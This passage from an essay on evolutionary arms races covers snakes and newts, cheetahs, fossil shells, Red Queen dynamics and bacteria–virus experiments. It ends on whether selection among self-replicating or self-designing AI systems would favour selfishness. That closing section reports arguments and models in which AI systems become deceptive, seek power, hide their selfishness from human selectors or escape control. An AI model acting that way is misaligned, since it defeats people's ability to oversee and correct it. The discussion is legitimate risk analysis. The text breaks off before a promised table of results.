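Muscles show a larger effect. Del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, found that muscles from resistant common garter snakes twitched with about a fifth of the force of muscles from snakes without resistance. In a second species with different mutations, the figure was about a third. When the researchers built the four changes into a rat sodium channel, it opened at the usual voltage but let through 54% less current. Resistance weakens the snake in both studies, but the apparent mechanism differs, perhaps because one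 used a snake channel and the other a rat channel.

Neither study measured whether weaker snakes leave fewer offspring. Both compared snakes from different populations, which may differ in other ways. But faster garter snakes survive better in some populations, and garter snakes have to escape birds and mammals. In California, the most resistant channel is common where newts are toxic and is replaced by the original type within about 150 kilometres. One would expect this pattern if resistance were a disadvantage wherever snakes don't need it.

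This limit differs from the one on tree height. A resistant channel probably takes no more material to build than an ordinary one, so snakes can evolve much greater resistance without devoting a larger share of their resources to it, but they lose strength.

### Whether the newts are racing too

The snakes have clearly adapted to the newts, but the reverse is less clear. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, sampled both species at nine places along a 611-kilometre line through Washington and Oregon. To measure how closely related the populations were, they also compared stretches of DNA that selection probably does not affect. A trait that has adapted to local enemies should differ from place to place in ways that this relatedness does not predict.

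Snake resistance passed this test. Newt toxicity explained about half of the variation in resistance, and the snakes' relatedness did not explain it well. Along the line, resistance changed fastest 310 kilometres from where the snakes' background DNA changed fastest. Newt toxicity and newt DNA changed fastest at points only 19 kilometres apart. The newts' relatedness explained 82% of the variation in their toxicity, and once the researchers had allowed for it, snake resistance explained no additional variation.

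The newts may still be responding to the snakes. Their background DNA and the climate both change steadily from north to south, so anything else that changes along that line will tend to correlate with both. Newts that move between populations could also spread toxicity from places with strong selection to places without it. Hague and colleagues still attribute the extreme toxicity in central Oregon to an arms race. But elsewhere, a match between a toxic newt and a resistant snake may only mean that the snake has adapted to the newts already there.

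The newts were poisonous long before their arms race with snakes. *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts* dates lower levels of toxicity to about 30 million years ago, so the race can explain why the newts became so toxic but not why they were toxic to begin with. The newts also had to evolve resistance to their own poison.

This is nevertheless one of the best-understood arms races, partly because it is simple. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* points out that it involves one toxin and a few channels, whereas most traits that matter between enemies depend on many genes. When many genes are involved, one side may be less likely to escape suddenly, because no single mutation would make enough difference.

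### Lions, zebras, cheetahs and impalas

Running speed is a trait of this more complicated kind. In *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, Alan Wilson and colleagues (2018) used collars to record how wild animals in Botswana moved, and measured the power of individual muscle fibres from small samples. Cheetahs and impalas were faster than lions and zebras, and better at accelerating and turning. Compared with their prey, both lions (which hunt zebras) and cheetahs (which hunt impalas) had muscle fibres that were 20% more powerful, and could accelerate 37% harder and brake 72% harder.

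Prey often escape anyway because they choose when to turn, and the predator has to react. They can use this advantage best when they are not running flat out. The tightest circle that an animal can run has a radius of

radius = speed² / sideways acceleration

If an impala can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second per second, its tightest circle at 20 metres per second has a radius of 40 metres. At 10 metres per second, the radius is only 10 metres, and the impala can turn 57 degrees in a second instead of 29. Because it is below top speed, it can also still speed up, which makes its next move harder to predict. A cheetah that arrives at 14 metres per second would need almost twice the impala's sideways acceleration to follow the same curve. It must brake or overshoot, which helps explain why braking hard is so useful to a predator.

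Wilson and colleagues simulated hunts using their measurements and found that prey were more likely to survive hunts at lower speeds. The simulations also suggested that a predator has to be more athletic than its prey to catch enough of them, so the cheetah's greater power does not show that it has won the race.

Real cheetahs also slow down during a chase. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* reports that they first sprint to close the gap, at up to 19 metres per second in the recorded hunts, then slow down five to eight seconds before the end so that they can follow the prey's turns. *Understanding Trophic Interactions in a Warming World* likewise describes a successful chase as a compromise between speed, manoeuvrability and predictability.

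These measurements are good evidence of what decides a chase, but weaker evidence of an arms race. The more athletic predator does hunt the more athletic prey, but with only two pairs of species, this could easily be a coincidence. Cheetahs and impalas are also much lighter than lions and zebras, which may explain part of the difference in turning. Wilson, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators*, link greater mass to worse turning. The collars recorded living animals over a short period, so they cannot show whether any of the four species has become faster.

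### Drilled and broken shells

Fossils can show change over time. In *Evolution and Escalation* (1987), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that enemies have been the main cause of long-term evolutionary change, and that the dangers organisms face and their defences have both increased over geological time.

Vermeij's escalation hypothesis does not require an arms race in the strict sense, in which predator and prey each evolve in response to the other. Snails may evolve thicker shells because crabs crush them, while crabs evolve stronger claws because of other crabs and the fish that eat crabs. Vermeij thought this one-sided pattern was common, since an animal's enemies are usually a greater threat to it than its food is.

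Shells are useful for studying predator–prey races because they preserve evidence of individual attacks. Some predatory snails drill through a shell to eat the animal inside. A complete hole usually means the snail killed its prey, while an incomplete one usually means the attack failed. Crabs and fish break shells, and prey that survive may repair the damage, which leaves a scar.

Vermeij, Schindel and Zipser reported in 1981 that repaired breaks were more common in snail shells from the Late Cretaceous onwards than in much older ones. This fits the escalation hypothesis, but scars are hard to interpret because they form only when a snail survives an attack. Suppose crabs attack 400 of 1,000 snails and kill 300. Then 100 of the 700 survivors (14%) have scars. If thicker shells reduce the kills to 100, with the same number of attacks, 300 of the 900 survivors (33%) have scars. A rise in scars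 may therefore mean more attacks, better defences or both.

Kelley and Hansen counted drill holes in tens of thousands of fossil shells from the coastal plains of the United States and found that drilling rose and fell in episodes instead of increasing steadily. Klompmaker and colleagues (2017) measured the size of the holes, since larger predators drill larger holes. Over almost 500 million years, the holes became much larger but the drilled prey did not, so predators evidently grew relative to their prey. The prey may have responded in other ways, for instance with thicker shells or by burrowing. Klompmaker and colleagues suggested that the predators grew partly because they were themselves preyed on, which would fit Vermeij's one-sided version of escalation better than an arms race.

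The oldest detailed case is *Lapworthella fasciculata*, an animal with tiny shells that lived in what is now South Australia about 517 million years ago, early in the Cambrian period. Bicknell and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 shells with holes that a predator probably made. The shells became thicker across successive layers of rock as holes became more common, and the researchers interpret this as the earliest known arms race.

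Here the evidence does cover change over time, and thicker shells are a plausible response to a predator that makes holes. Whether the predator also adapted is less certain. More holes could mean that it had become better at piercing thick shells, that there were more predators, or that other prey had become scarcer. Nobody knows what the predator was, so its mouthparts can't be checked for change. Each animal also probably carried many of these small shells as armour, so a hole in one was not necessarily fatal.

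### Why better predators need not produce better prey

Poor evidence may not be the only reason that no counter-adaptation has been found in these cases. Peter Abrams argued in 1986 that mathematical models do not generally support the idea that an improvement on one side selects for an improvement on the other. One reason is that the numbers of predators and prey also change.

Suppose a predator that eats only one kind of prey must make 50 kills a year to replace itself. A predator with 1% more skill than average then makes half a kill more. If the prey become good enough at escaping to halve the predators' success rate, predators starve and their numbers fall. The prey multiply until each remaining predator meets twice as many prey as before and again makes 50 kills a year. An extra 1% of skill still brings half an extra kill. Selection on the predators may have been stronger while they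 were starving, but it returns to its original strength. McLean and colleagues list this effect among the objections to the life–dinner principle, though their own model excludes it by keeping both populations constant.

The same can happen to prey. Suppose only predators limit the prey population, and without them its birth rate would exceed its death rate by 0.5 a year. Predation must then add 0.5 a year to the death rate to keep the population steady. If the predators become twice as deadly, they first deplete their prey and then decline themselves. Once both populations settle, predation again adds 0.5 a year to the death rate, and prey gain no more from escaping than before. If food also limits the prey, selection for escape does become stronger, because scarcer prey have more to eat and raise more young, so the population can withstand heavier predation.

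Zu, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, let both numbers and traits change, and gave both attack and defence a drawback. In their model, prey stop improving their defences when

growth lost to a little more defence = reduction in capture rate × number of predators

so a fall in the number of predators weakens selection for defence. Depending on how quickly the benefits and drawbacks increase, the two species may settle at stable levels of attack and defence or go through repeated cycles in which both rise and fall. One species may also split into a strongly and a weakly armed form. In one case, the predators split and the better-armed form later died out.

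### Why dangerous prey may be an exception

Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. argued in 1999 that predators are more likely to enter an arms race if their prey are dangerous. A fox that fails to catch a rabbit can try another, and its failure may have had more to do with luck than with its speed. A snake that swallows a newt too toxic for it may die, and its survival depends directly on its resistance. Dangerous prey therefore impose strong selection on the trait that predators need to overcome their defence.

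In Abrams's argument, harmless prey that become better at escaping also become more abundant, which makes up for the predator's failed attacks. But an abundance of poisonous newts does not help a snake that cannot survive eating one.

The newts and snakes fit this argument well. Hanifin and colleagues found that snakes were ahead in every mismatch, and Hague and colleagues found that at all nine of their sites, snakes were on average more resistant than a perfect match required. Both results are the reverse of what the life–dinner principle predicts. But the Brodies helped develop the argument while studying these animals, so the newts are not an independent test of it. Predators can also respond to dangerous prey by avoiding them, and garter snakes have other amphibians to eat.

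Cheetahs may be a counterexample to the idea that only dangerous prey can exert strong selection on predators. An impala is much less dangerous to a cheetah than a toxic newt is to a snake, yet cheetahs have evolved extraordinary speed and braking ability. Competition between cheetahs for the same prey may have contributed, though.

### How these races end

Nobody has counted the outcomes of predator–prey races in a representative sample of species. The newts and snakes come closest, because the two have met in many places. At 18 of the 28 sites, both sides could still exert selection on each other, so the race may be continuing or may have settled into a stalemate. At four, the snakes have escaped the race, and at the other six there is little sign that a race ever took place. These proportions may be unusual, since one protein gives the snakes an easy way to get ahead.

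The nearest thing to a stalemate on the savanna is a chase that either animal can win. The greatest possible speed is not necessarily best for either species, because speed makes turning harder and legs and muscles have other uses. The snakes' weaker muscles suggest a similar limit on resistance, which del Carlo and colleagues think may slow its evolution. The shells show that predators can evolve to be larger over hundreds of millions of years without their prey growing to match.

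None of these cases shows an animal putting everything into the race, though the evidence is indirect because none of the studies measured the share of resources that went into attack or defence. But predators and prey have to do more than beat each other. A zebra that escapes every lion still has to digest grass, fight off disease and raise a foal, and a snake that can eat any newt still has to crawl away from a hawk.

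## Red Queen dynamics: constant change without lasting gain

Some garter snakes have escaped their arms race with newts, but hawks, parasites and other snakes go on evolving around them. In 1973, the American biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that nearly every species keeps adapting but on average gains no lasting advantage, because its enemies and competitors adapt too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass*. If it is right, evolution never stops, but it doesn't follow that organisms must devote ever more of their resources to rivalry.

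### The law of constant extinction

Van Valen reached the hypothesis by studying how long groups of organisms last. He counted how many genera or families of mammals, clams and many other organisms had survived for at least 5 million years, at least 10 million, and so on. His survivorship curves covered more than 25,000 groups. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, he wanted to show that groups become more likely to die out as they age, but found that they do not.

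Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, gives the pattern as a formula:

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

N₀ is the number of groups at the start, N(t) is the number that survive to age t, and λ is the extinction rate. If λ is 0.1 per million years, 1,000 genera shrink to about 905 after one million years, 607 after five and 368 after ten. Half have died out after ln 2/λ, or 6.9 million years. The graph is a straight line when the number of survivors is plotted on a logarithmic scale. It would flatten with age if older genera were less likely to go extinct than younger ones, and steepen if they were more likely to.

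In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen later described the law as applying within ecologically similar groups, each with its own extinction rate. The law also concerns how old a genus is, not when it lived, so a catastrophe that killed the same proportion of young and old genera would not contradict it.

The result is puzzling because a genus that has been adapting for 20 million years ought to be safer than a new one. According to *Red Queen hypothesis*, Van Valen inferred that the evolution of other species makes a group's surroundings worse at a roughly constant rate. Fisher described the same deterioration on a much shorter timescale. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen thought of fitness as a palaeontologist, in terms of avoiding extinction. Biologists have since applied the idea mostly to genes within populations.

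### Whether one species' gain is another's loss

Van Valen explained the balance between improvement and deterioration by assuming that evolution is a zero-sum game, in which any gain by one species equals the combined losses of the species it interacts with. He restated this assumption in terms of energy in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980). In a forest, the sunlight one plant uses is unavailable to others. The material that plants make with it can be used as fuel only once, whether a deer, a beetle or a fungus burns it. On this view, a species' fitness is roughly the amount of this energy it controls.

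Van Valen admitted exceptions, including new islands, the first colonisation of the land and the aftermath of great extinctions. His evidence for a steady total supply was also loose. He cited geochemical data suggesting that worldwide photosynthesis had long stayed constant "within an order of magnitude", which leaves room for a tenfold change. He thought this was enough because such slow changes matter little while species are competing. Vermeij's escalation hypothesis also makes enemies the main force in evolution, but in *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013), he and Roopnarine argued against Van Valen that the pool of resources can grow. They found Red Queen dynamics in only a small minority of the outcomes they examined.

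Even if the supply of energy is fixed, the share that goes into offspring can change. As in the height game, two tree species that both grow taller can capture the same amount of light as before but have less energy left for seeds. Fungi and beetles eventually eat the extra wood, so the energy budget of the whole forest still balances. Van Valen himself noted that two species can easily evolve ways of interfering with each other that leave both with less energy, and that another species may take some of what they lose. A race can therefore be wasteful for the species in it even if the community as a whole is zero-sum.

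### Maynard Smith's objection

In 1976, Maynard Smith objected that Van Valen's conclusion follows only if gains and losses balance exactly. His argument uses a species' lag, which is how far the species falls short of the best it could do in its present surroundings. Natural selection reduces this lag, while the evolution of other species increases it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that every species removes a tenth of its lag in each period, and each unit of progress adds a total of k units to the lags of other species. The average lag then changes by a fraction −0.1 × (1 − k) per period, so the result is sensitive to k.

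| Lag that each unit of progress causes in others (k) | Change in average lag per period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2% | Evolution slows to a halt |
| 1 | none | Evolution continues at a steady pace |
| 1.2 | +2% | Species fall further behind until some die out |

The zero-sum assumption means that k is exactly 1, but natural selection doesn't guarantee that value. If k is 0.8, the average lag halves about every 34 periods, and species eventually become so well adapted to one another that they stop evolving until something else, such as the climate, changes.

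In 1984, Stenseth and Maynard Smith developed this into a fuller model in which both the number of species and their average lag could change. Solé reports that evolution in the model could continue indefinitely in an unchanging physical environment. But under other conditions it stopped, so we cannot tell from theory alone which happens in nature.

### Later tests of the fossil pattern

Palaeontologists soon questioned Van Valen's methods as well as his explanation. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves and Van Valen's Law*, Raup considered the curves valuable but proposed better ways to analyse them. Later results have varied with the group and the period.

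Mammals fit the law well. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on fossil species rather than genera or families. Constant extinction best described 16 of the 19 orders with enough data, including all of the largest, though the fit was weak in one of the 16. Žliobaitė also found that how long a species lasts is effectively independent of its body size. Large bodies may help individuals beat their rivals, but they do not seem to have made mammal species last longer.

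Other groups fit the law less well. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues' *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (2025) found that shark and ray species were at greater risk of extinction in their first four million years. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age made no difference in insects during stable periods, but older lineages were more likely to die out in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian. That paper also cites work showing higher risk among young lineages of carnivores, an order that followed the law in Žliobaitė's analysis, so the results seem to depend on the method as well as the group.

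Older marine genera may survive better than young ones because fragile genera die early, not because genera improve with age. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, gave each simulated genus a fixed toughness and had each extinction event remove the weakest, so the remaining genera were tougher on average. Populations that limit rivalry effectively become more common among survivors in the same way. The model explained 25% of the variation in survival across 84 events. Adding luck raised this to 64%, but letting toughness change with age barely improved it further. The fall in extinction risk with age across marine genera as a whole contradicts Van Valen's law as he stated it, but the model's results support his broader suspicion that individual lineages do not become steadily better at surviving.

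None of these patterns shows what caused the extinctions. If changes in climate killed a random tenth of genera every million years, the survivorship curve would be straight even if no species affected any other. The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named this kind of explanation the Court Jester, after the unpredictable fools of medieval courts. According to Solé, living enemies probably dominate over short periods and small areas, while climate and the movement of continents matter more on larger scales. Solé also cites a 2013 study of land mammals by Quental and Marshall as strong support for the Red Queen over physical causes.

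Chance can also produce similar curves. Saulsbury and colleagues showed that a model in which all species are ecologically identical accurately predicts the extinction rates of graptoloids, an ancient group of plankton. In this model, young species die out more often than old ones. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replied that a good fit doesn't show that the model is right. Johnson added that the Red Queen hypothesis is also compatible with higher risk among young species, which may live in only a small area. But if the hypothesis fits both constant and falling risk, survivorship curves are a poor test of it, and better evidence has to come from species whose evolution researchers can follow directly.

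### Escalation, fluctuation and chase

Van Valen applied the Red Queen hypothesis to every kind of conflict between species. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) argue that competition is unlikely to keep evolution going because competing species tend to diverge, as Dawkins and Krebs had noted. Hosts and parasites cannot separate, since the parasite needs the host. Brockhurst and colleagues describe three ways such enemies can keep each other evolving.

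In escalation, the side with more of some trait wins. Camellias protect their seeds with a thick fruit wall, and weevils bore through it with a long snout. Thicker walls select for longer snouts, which in turn select for thicker walls.

In fluctuating dynamics, a parasite has to match its host to infect it, as a key matches a lock. Parasites evolve to infect the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage. The rare types then become common, and the parasites adapt to them. Certain freshwater snails and their parasitic worms seem to evolve this way. The hosts need many types of defense, but newer types don't have to be stronger than older ones.

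In an evolutionary chase, the victim evolves away from its enemy and the enemy follows. The chase can take many directions because it involves many traits. Crossbills, for example, have bills suited to the shape of the pine cones they open, and both bills and cones differ from place to place.

| Process | What decides an encounter | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Which side has more of a trait | Rises until something stops it |
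| Fluctuation | Whether the parasite matches the host | Need not change |
| Chase | How closely the enemy has followed the victim | May rise or fall with each new defence |

Only escalation pushes investment upwards without an obvious limit, and even it need not go on forever. Brockhurst and colleagues note that the two sides may reach a stable balance, or one may die out. If extreme traits have drawbacks, both sides may de-escalate and start again. Evidence of de-escalation in nature is scarce, but Brockhurst and colleagues see possible signs of it in wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them, and in places where snakes have far more resistance than they need against the local newts.

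### Bacteria and viruses that evolve together

Escalation and fluctuation can look the same at any one moment, so researchers test enemies from different times against each other. With microbes, they can freeze samples during an experiment, thaw them later and expose bacteria to viruses from the past, present and future. If the conflict has been escalating, viruses infect bacteria from the past more easily than bacteria from the future. If it has been fluctuating, bacteria may resist viruses from both the past and the future better than those of their own time, as The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* (2019) explains. But *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns that a short experiment may capture only the rising part of a cycle, which researchers could mistake for an arms race.

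Buckling and Rainey used this method in 2002 with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that lives on plants, and a virus that kills it. They started separate cultures with genetically identical bacteria and viruses, then repeatedly transferred a small sample of each culture to fresh broth. The bacteria came to resist more types of virus, and the viruses came to infect more types of bacteria. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, report that the two kept evolving in response to each other in experiments lasting about 450 bacterial generations. The cultures also diverged, so bacteria in one could evolve defences that bacteria in another lacked.

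Earlier experiments with *Escherichia coli* gave a very different result. By Koskella and Brockhurst's count, the races lasted between half a round and one and a half rounds, where a round is the evolution of resistance followed by a virus that overcomes it. They ended when the bacteria changed or lost the surface molecule the virus attached to, and the virus could not adapt. Bacteria can alter or lose such a molecule in many ways, but a virus has few ways to bind to the altered version or to a different molecule. A virus that evolves to attach to a new molecule can restart the race, as happened in a later experiment with *E. coli*. Koskella and Brockhurst suspect that the early races were short partly because both the bacteria and the viruses had spent many generations in laboratories.

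The race in *Pseudomonas* did not keep escalating either. Hall and colleagues combined infection tests with sequences of the viral gene for the fibre that attaches to the host. They reported in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) that escalation slowed over time while fluctuation continued. According to Koskella and Brockhurst, escalation dominated for the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations. After about 250, new types of bacteria and viruses kept replacing old ones, but the bacteria did not become resistant to a wider range of viruses, and the viruses did not become able to infect a wider range of bacteria.

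### How rising costs turn escalation into fluctuation

Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing drawbacks of being a generalist. Resistance often alters surface molecules that the bacterium needs for other purposes, so each new resistance can leave the cell less healthy. Viruses that infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly, though biologists understand this drawback less well.

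An invented example shows how this can stop escalation without stopping evolution. Suppose a bacterium's first defence reduces its offspring by 1% of the number it would have with no defences, its second by another 2%, its third by another 3%, and so on. Each defence works against one type of virus. A common virus would reduce the offspring of bacteria without the right defence by 4.5%.

Bacteria gain from adding defences until they have four, because the fourth reduces offspring by 4% but prevents a 4.5% loss. A fifth would reduce offspring by 5%, which is more than it would save. Suppose a new virus becomes common while one of the old viruses becomes so rare that it would reduce offspring by only 1%. A bacterium that swaps its defence against the old virus for one against the new virus gains 3.5 percentage points and still has four defences. The old virus can then spread again, since fewer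 bacteria resist it. The bacteria keep changing which viruses they resist, while their defences still reduce offspring by 10% in total.

The number of defences that bacteria carry can also rise and fall. If viruses overcome all four, the defences still slow the bacteria's growth but no longer protect them, so bacteria with fewer defences spread. Viruses that infect fewer types of bacteria but grow faster can then replace the generalists, and bacteria benefit from having more defences again.

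*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) tested whether nutrient levels affect which process occurs. The researchers compared six cultures in rich broth with six in broth that had a tenth of the nutrients. Each culture began with about 100 million bacteria and 100,000 viruses, and they moved a hundredth of it to fresh broth every two days, 12 times in all. From each culture, they sampled 20 bacteria and 20 viruses at each of six time points and tested all 14,400 pairings of bacterium and virus.

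Five of the six nutrient-rich cultures escalated, but only two of the six nutrient-poor ones did. In three of the poor cultures, the range of resistance and infectivity rose and fell without a lasting trend. Extra nutrients intensified the arms race, as extra carbon dioxide did for the modelled trees.

Nutrients could have this effect in two ways. Well-fed bacteria may tolerate defences that would badly weaken hungry ones. Rich broth also supports more bacteria and viruses, so they meet more often, which makes defences more useful. Lopez Pascua and colleagues showed in a model that either mechanism could shift the balance between escalation and fluctuation, but their experiment changed both at once. The experiment also lasted only twelve transfers, or about 80 bacterial generations, so it does not show how long the escalation in the rich cultures would have continued.

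In soil, coevolution between the same bacteria and viruses fluctuates from the start instead of escalating. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that this is because resistance is a greater burden where nutrients are scarce. Most bacteria live with fewer nutrients than laboratory broth provides, so experiments in broth may make long arms races look more common than they are.

### Water fleas and parasites from old pond mud

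In a study published in 2007, Decaestecker and colleagues compared hosts and parasites from different times in a natural setting. The water flea *Daphnia magna* produces dormant eggs that sink into the mud, where *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects it, leaves spores. Both the eggs and the spores can survive for decades. The researchers took mud from a pond, hatched eggs from layers of different ages, and exposed the water fleas to spores from their own layer and from older and younger layers.

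Parasites infected water fleas from their own layer more successfully than parasites from earlier or later layers did. Fluctuation predicts this pattern, whereas steady escalation should have made the parasites from later layers the most successful. The parasites had adapted to changes in their hosts within a few years, but on average they became little better at infecting them over the whole period. Decaestecker and colleagues reproduced the results with a model in which rare types had the advantage. The evidence is less direct than laboratory evidence because the researchers could not control other changes in the pond, and each layer of mud mixes several years together.

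The harm parasites caused to the water fleas they infected did increase steadily from the time the parasite first appeared in the mud. So one trait can fluctuate while another shows a lasting trend. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a similar mixture in roundworms that evolved alongside a bacterial parasite, with some genes fluctuating and others changing in one direction. However, a parasite may do more harm without putting a larger share of its resources into attack, so harm to hosts is not a measure of investment.

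Evolution can therefore continue endlessly without an endless rise in investment, but that investment can still be high. The level at which escalation stops depends on how much each defence protects reproduction and how much it reduces it. If the virus in the invented example reduced the offspring of undefended bacteria by 9.5% instead of 4.5%, the bacteria would keep adding defences until they had nine. They would then lose 45% of their potential offspring to their own defences every generation, while continuing to replace one defence with another.

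## Whether selection among self-replicating AI systems would favour total rivalry

The bacteria and viruses in these experiments evolve because their offspring vary and some variants multiply faster than others. That process doesn't depend on cells or DNA, so it might also act on AI systems that copy themselves or design their successors. The argument that it would end in total rivalry has five steps:

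1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems inherit many traits from earlier ones.
3. Some lineages of systems get more copies or more computing power than others, partly because of these traits.
4. Traits that help a lineage spread therefore become more common, whether or not anyone wants them.
5. When lineages compete for limited resources, the traits that spread are those that put ever more resources into outdoing rivals.

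In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an influential case for the first four steps. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI systems work best against their rivals, and expects those systems to be deceptive and to seek power. He is arguing that AI systems would be selfish, which isn't the same as total rivalry. Forest trees are selfish in the same sense, but they stop growing taller while they still have resources left for seeds.

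The fifth step comes from older essays about the distant future. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether competing colonists in space would burn up most of the resources they reached in order to spread slightly faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition might eliminate beings that spend resources on anything that doesn't help them reproduce.

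### Selection under human control

The first three steps resemble the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions, but point out that the conditions are minimal and that dog breeding meets them too.

Inheritance works differently in AI than in most animals. Engineers may replace a design completely instead of changing it slightly. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, and some publish their models for anyone to build on, so a new system may inherit as much from competitors' systems as from its own predecessors. A useful invention can therefore spread to every company without one lineage displacing the rest, which weakens selection between lineages.

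The more important difference is who does the selecting. Breeders made many dog breeds gentle and obedient by stopping aggressive animals from having puppies, but they bred fighting dogs to be aggressive. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, AI systems are domesticated as long as people control which ones reproduce. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI weapons for being lethal. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* similarly describes domesticated AI as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

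Human control therefore weakens the fourth step but may leave the fifth intact, because the owners of the systems may race each other. If two armies keep full control of their AI systems and each wants to defeat the other, both may choose systems that put nearly all their computing power into the contest.

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to argue that competition need not favour dangerous designs. Airlines compete hard, but passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards, so flying has become much safer. The example doesn't show how much competitors waste trying to beat each other. AI also has far more uses than an airliner, which makes it harder for regulators to foresee how it might go wrong.

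Engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand the inner workings of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred crops long before they knew about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but people still chose which plants to grow.

A harder objection is that an AI system might work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against the change. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

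They do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that escape human control, copy themselves and compete for computing power, which they compare to domestic animals going feral. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". He considers it better established than the more familiar argument that self-preservation and dominance help an AI system achieve almost any goal. He disagrees with Hendrycks mainly about whether AI systems will evolve under those conditions.

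### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Friederich noted that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself. AI systems now help design the next generation, a role that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes as "substantial and increasing", although people still decide which systems get computing power.

In Harris's model, each program designs its successors, and people set its fitness by deciding how much computing power those successors receive. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as a branching tree of programs in which no program returns to an earlier design.

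Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Its change over one generation is the sum of two terms:

change in average fitness = (variance in fitness ÷ average fitness) + design effect

The first term, the effect of selection, can't be negative. The design effect is the average difference in fitness between successors and the programs that designed them, giving more weight to programs with more successors.

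Suppose half of all programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so if every program copies itself exactly, the average rises to 2.5. But if the programs with a fitness of 3 design successors with a fitness of only 2, the design effect is −0.75 and the average falls to 1.75. In the extreme case, where there is only one line of programs, it could design worse and worse successors until its fitness approached zero, because selection would have no better line to favour.

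A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first has 3 descendants and the second has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line of descendants its lineage exponent. A system that used all its resources to seize computing power, and none to design good successors, might therefore win at first and lose later.

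Harris also proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Once a good program appears, its locked copies preserve its fitness and multiply faster than anything worse. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program may be so successful that its descendants far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if many of those descendants are useless. Poor programs can then remain a large part of the population.

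Without locked copies, average fitness may never settle, even if programs have a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as good as themselves. If that chance is a fifth and the highest fitness is 10, the population will still grow by a factor of at least 2 per generation in the long run.

In Harris's model, a program's fitness is a fixed number that doesn't depend on which other programs are running. It is more like the warmth of a thick coat than the advantage of large antlers. No program can gain by making its rivals worse off, so reaching maximum fitness doesn't mean reaching total rivalry. The model shows when selection among self-designing systems would be effective, but not how much of their resources those systems would devote to competing.

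It does, however, suggest an answer to Boudry and Friederich's point about deception. Suppose people judge AI systems partly by talking to them, so that a system gets more computing power both for being capable and for seeming better than it is. If capability can add at most 6 to fitness and deception at most 4, the population approaches a fitness of 10, with both at their maximum. No system has to be selfish to begin with, because the evaluators unintentionally reward deception. In the same way, people who tried to breed restrained systems might get systems that were good at looking restrained.

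This result assumes that a system can deceive without giving up any capability. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

### A model in which people and AI evolve together

Human control might also give way to mutual dependence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model an AI lineage with many copies, each of which either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to reproduce. Helping people slows a lineage's growth, and lineages that don't help share equally in any general benefit to AI from a thriving human population.

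Helping people can still benefit a lineage because all its copies share the same weaknesses. A fault in their common code or equipment may disable them all at once, and people may then prefer to restore the copies that helped them.

Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of AI generations and a helpful copy gives up a tenth of its resources. Lo and Zhao's formula then gives these results:

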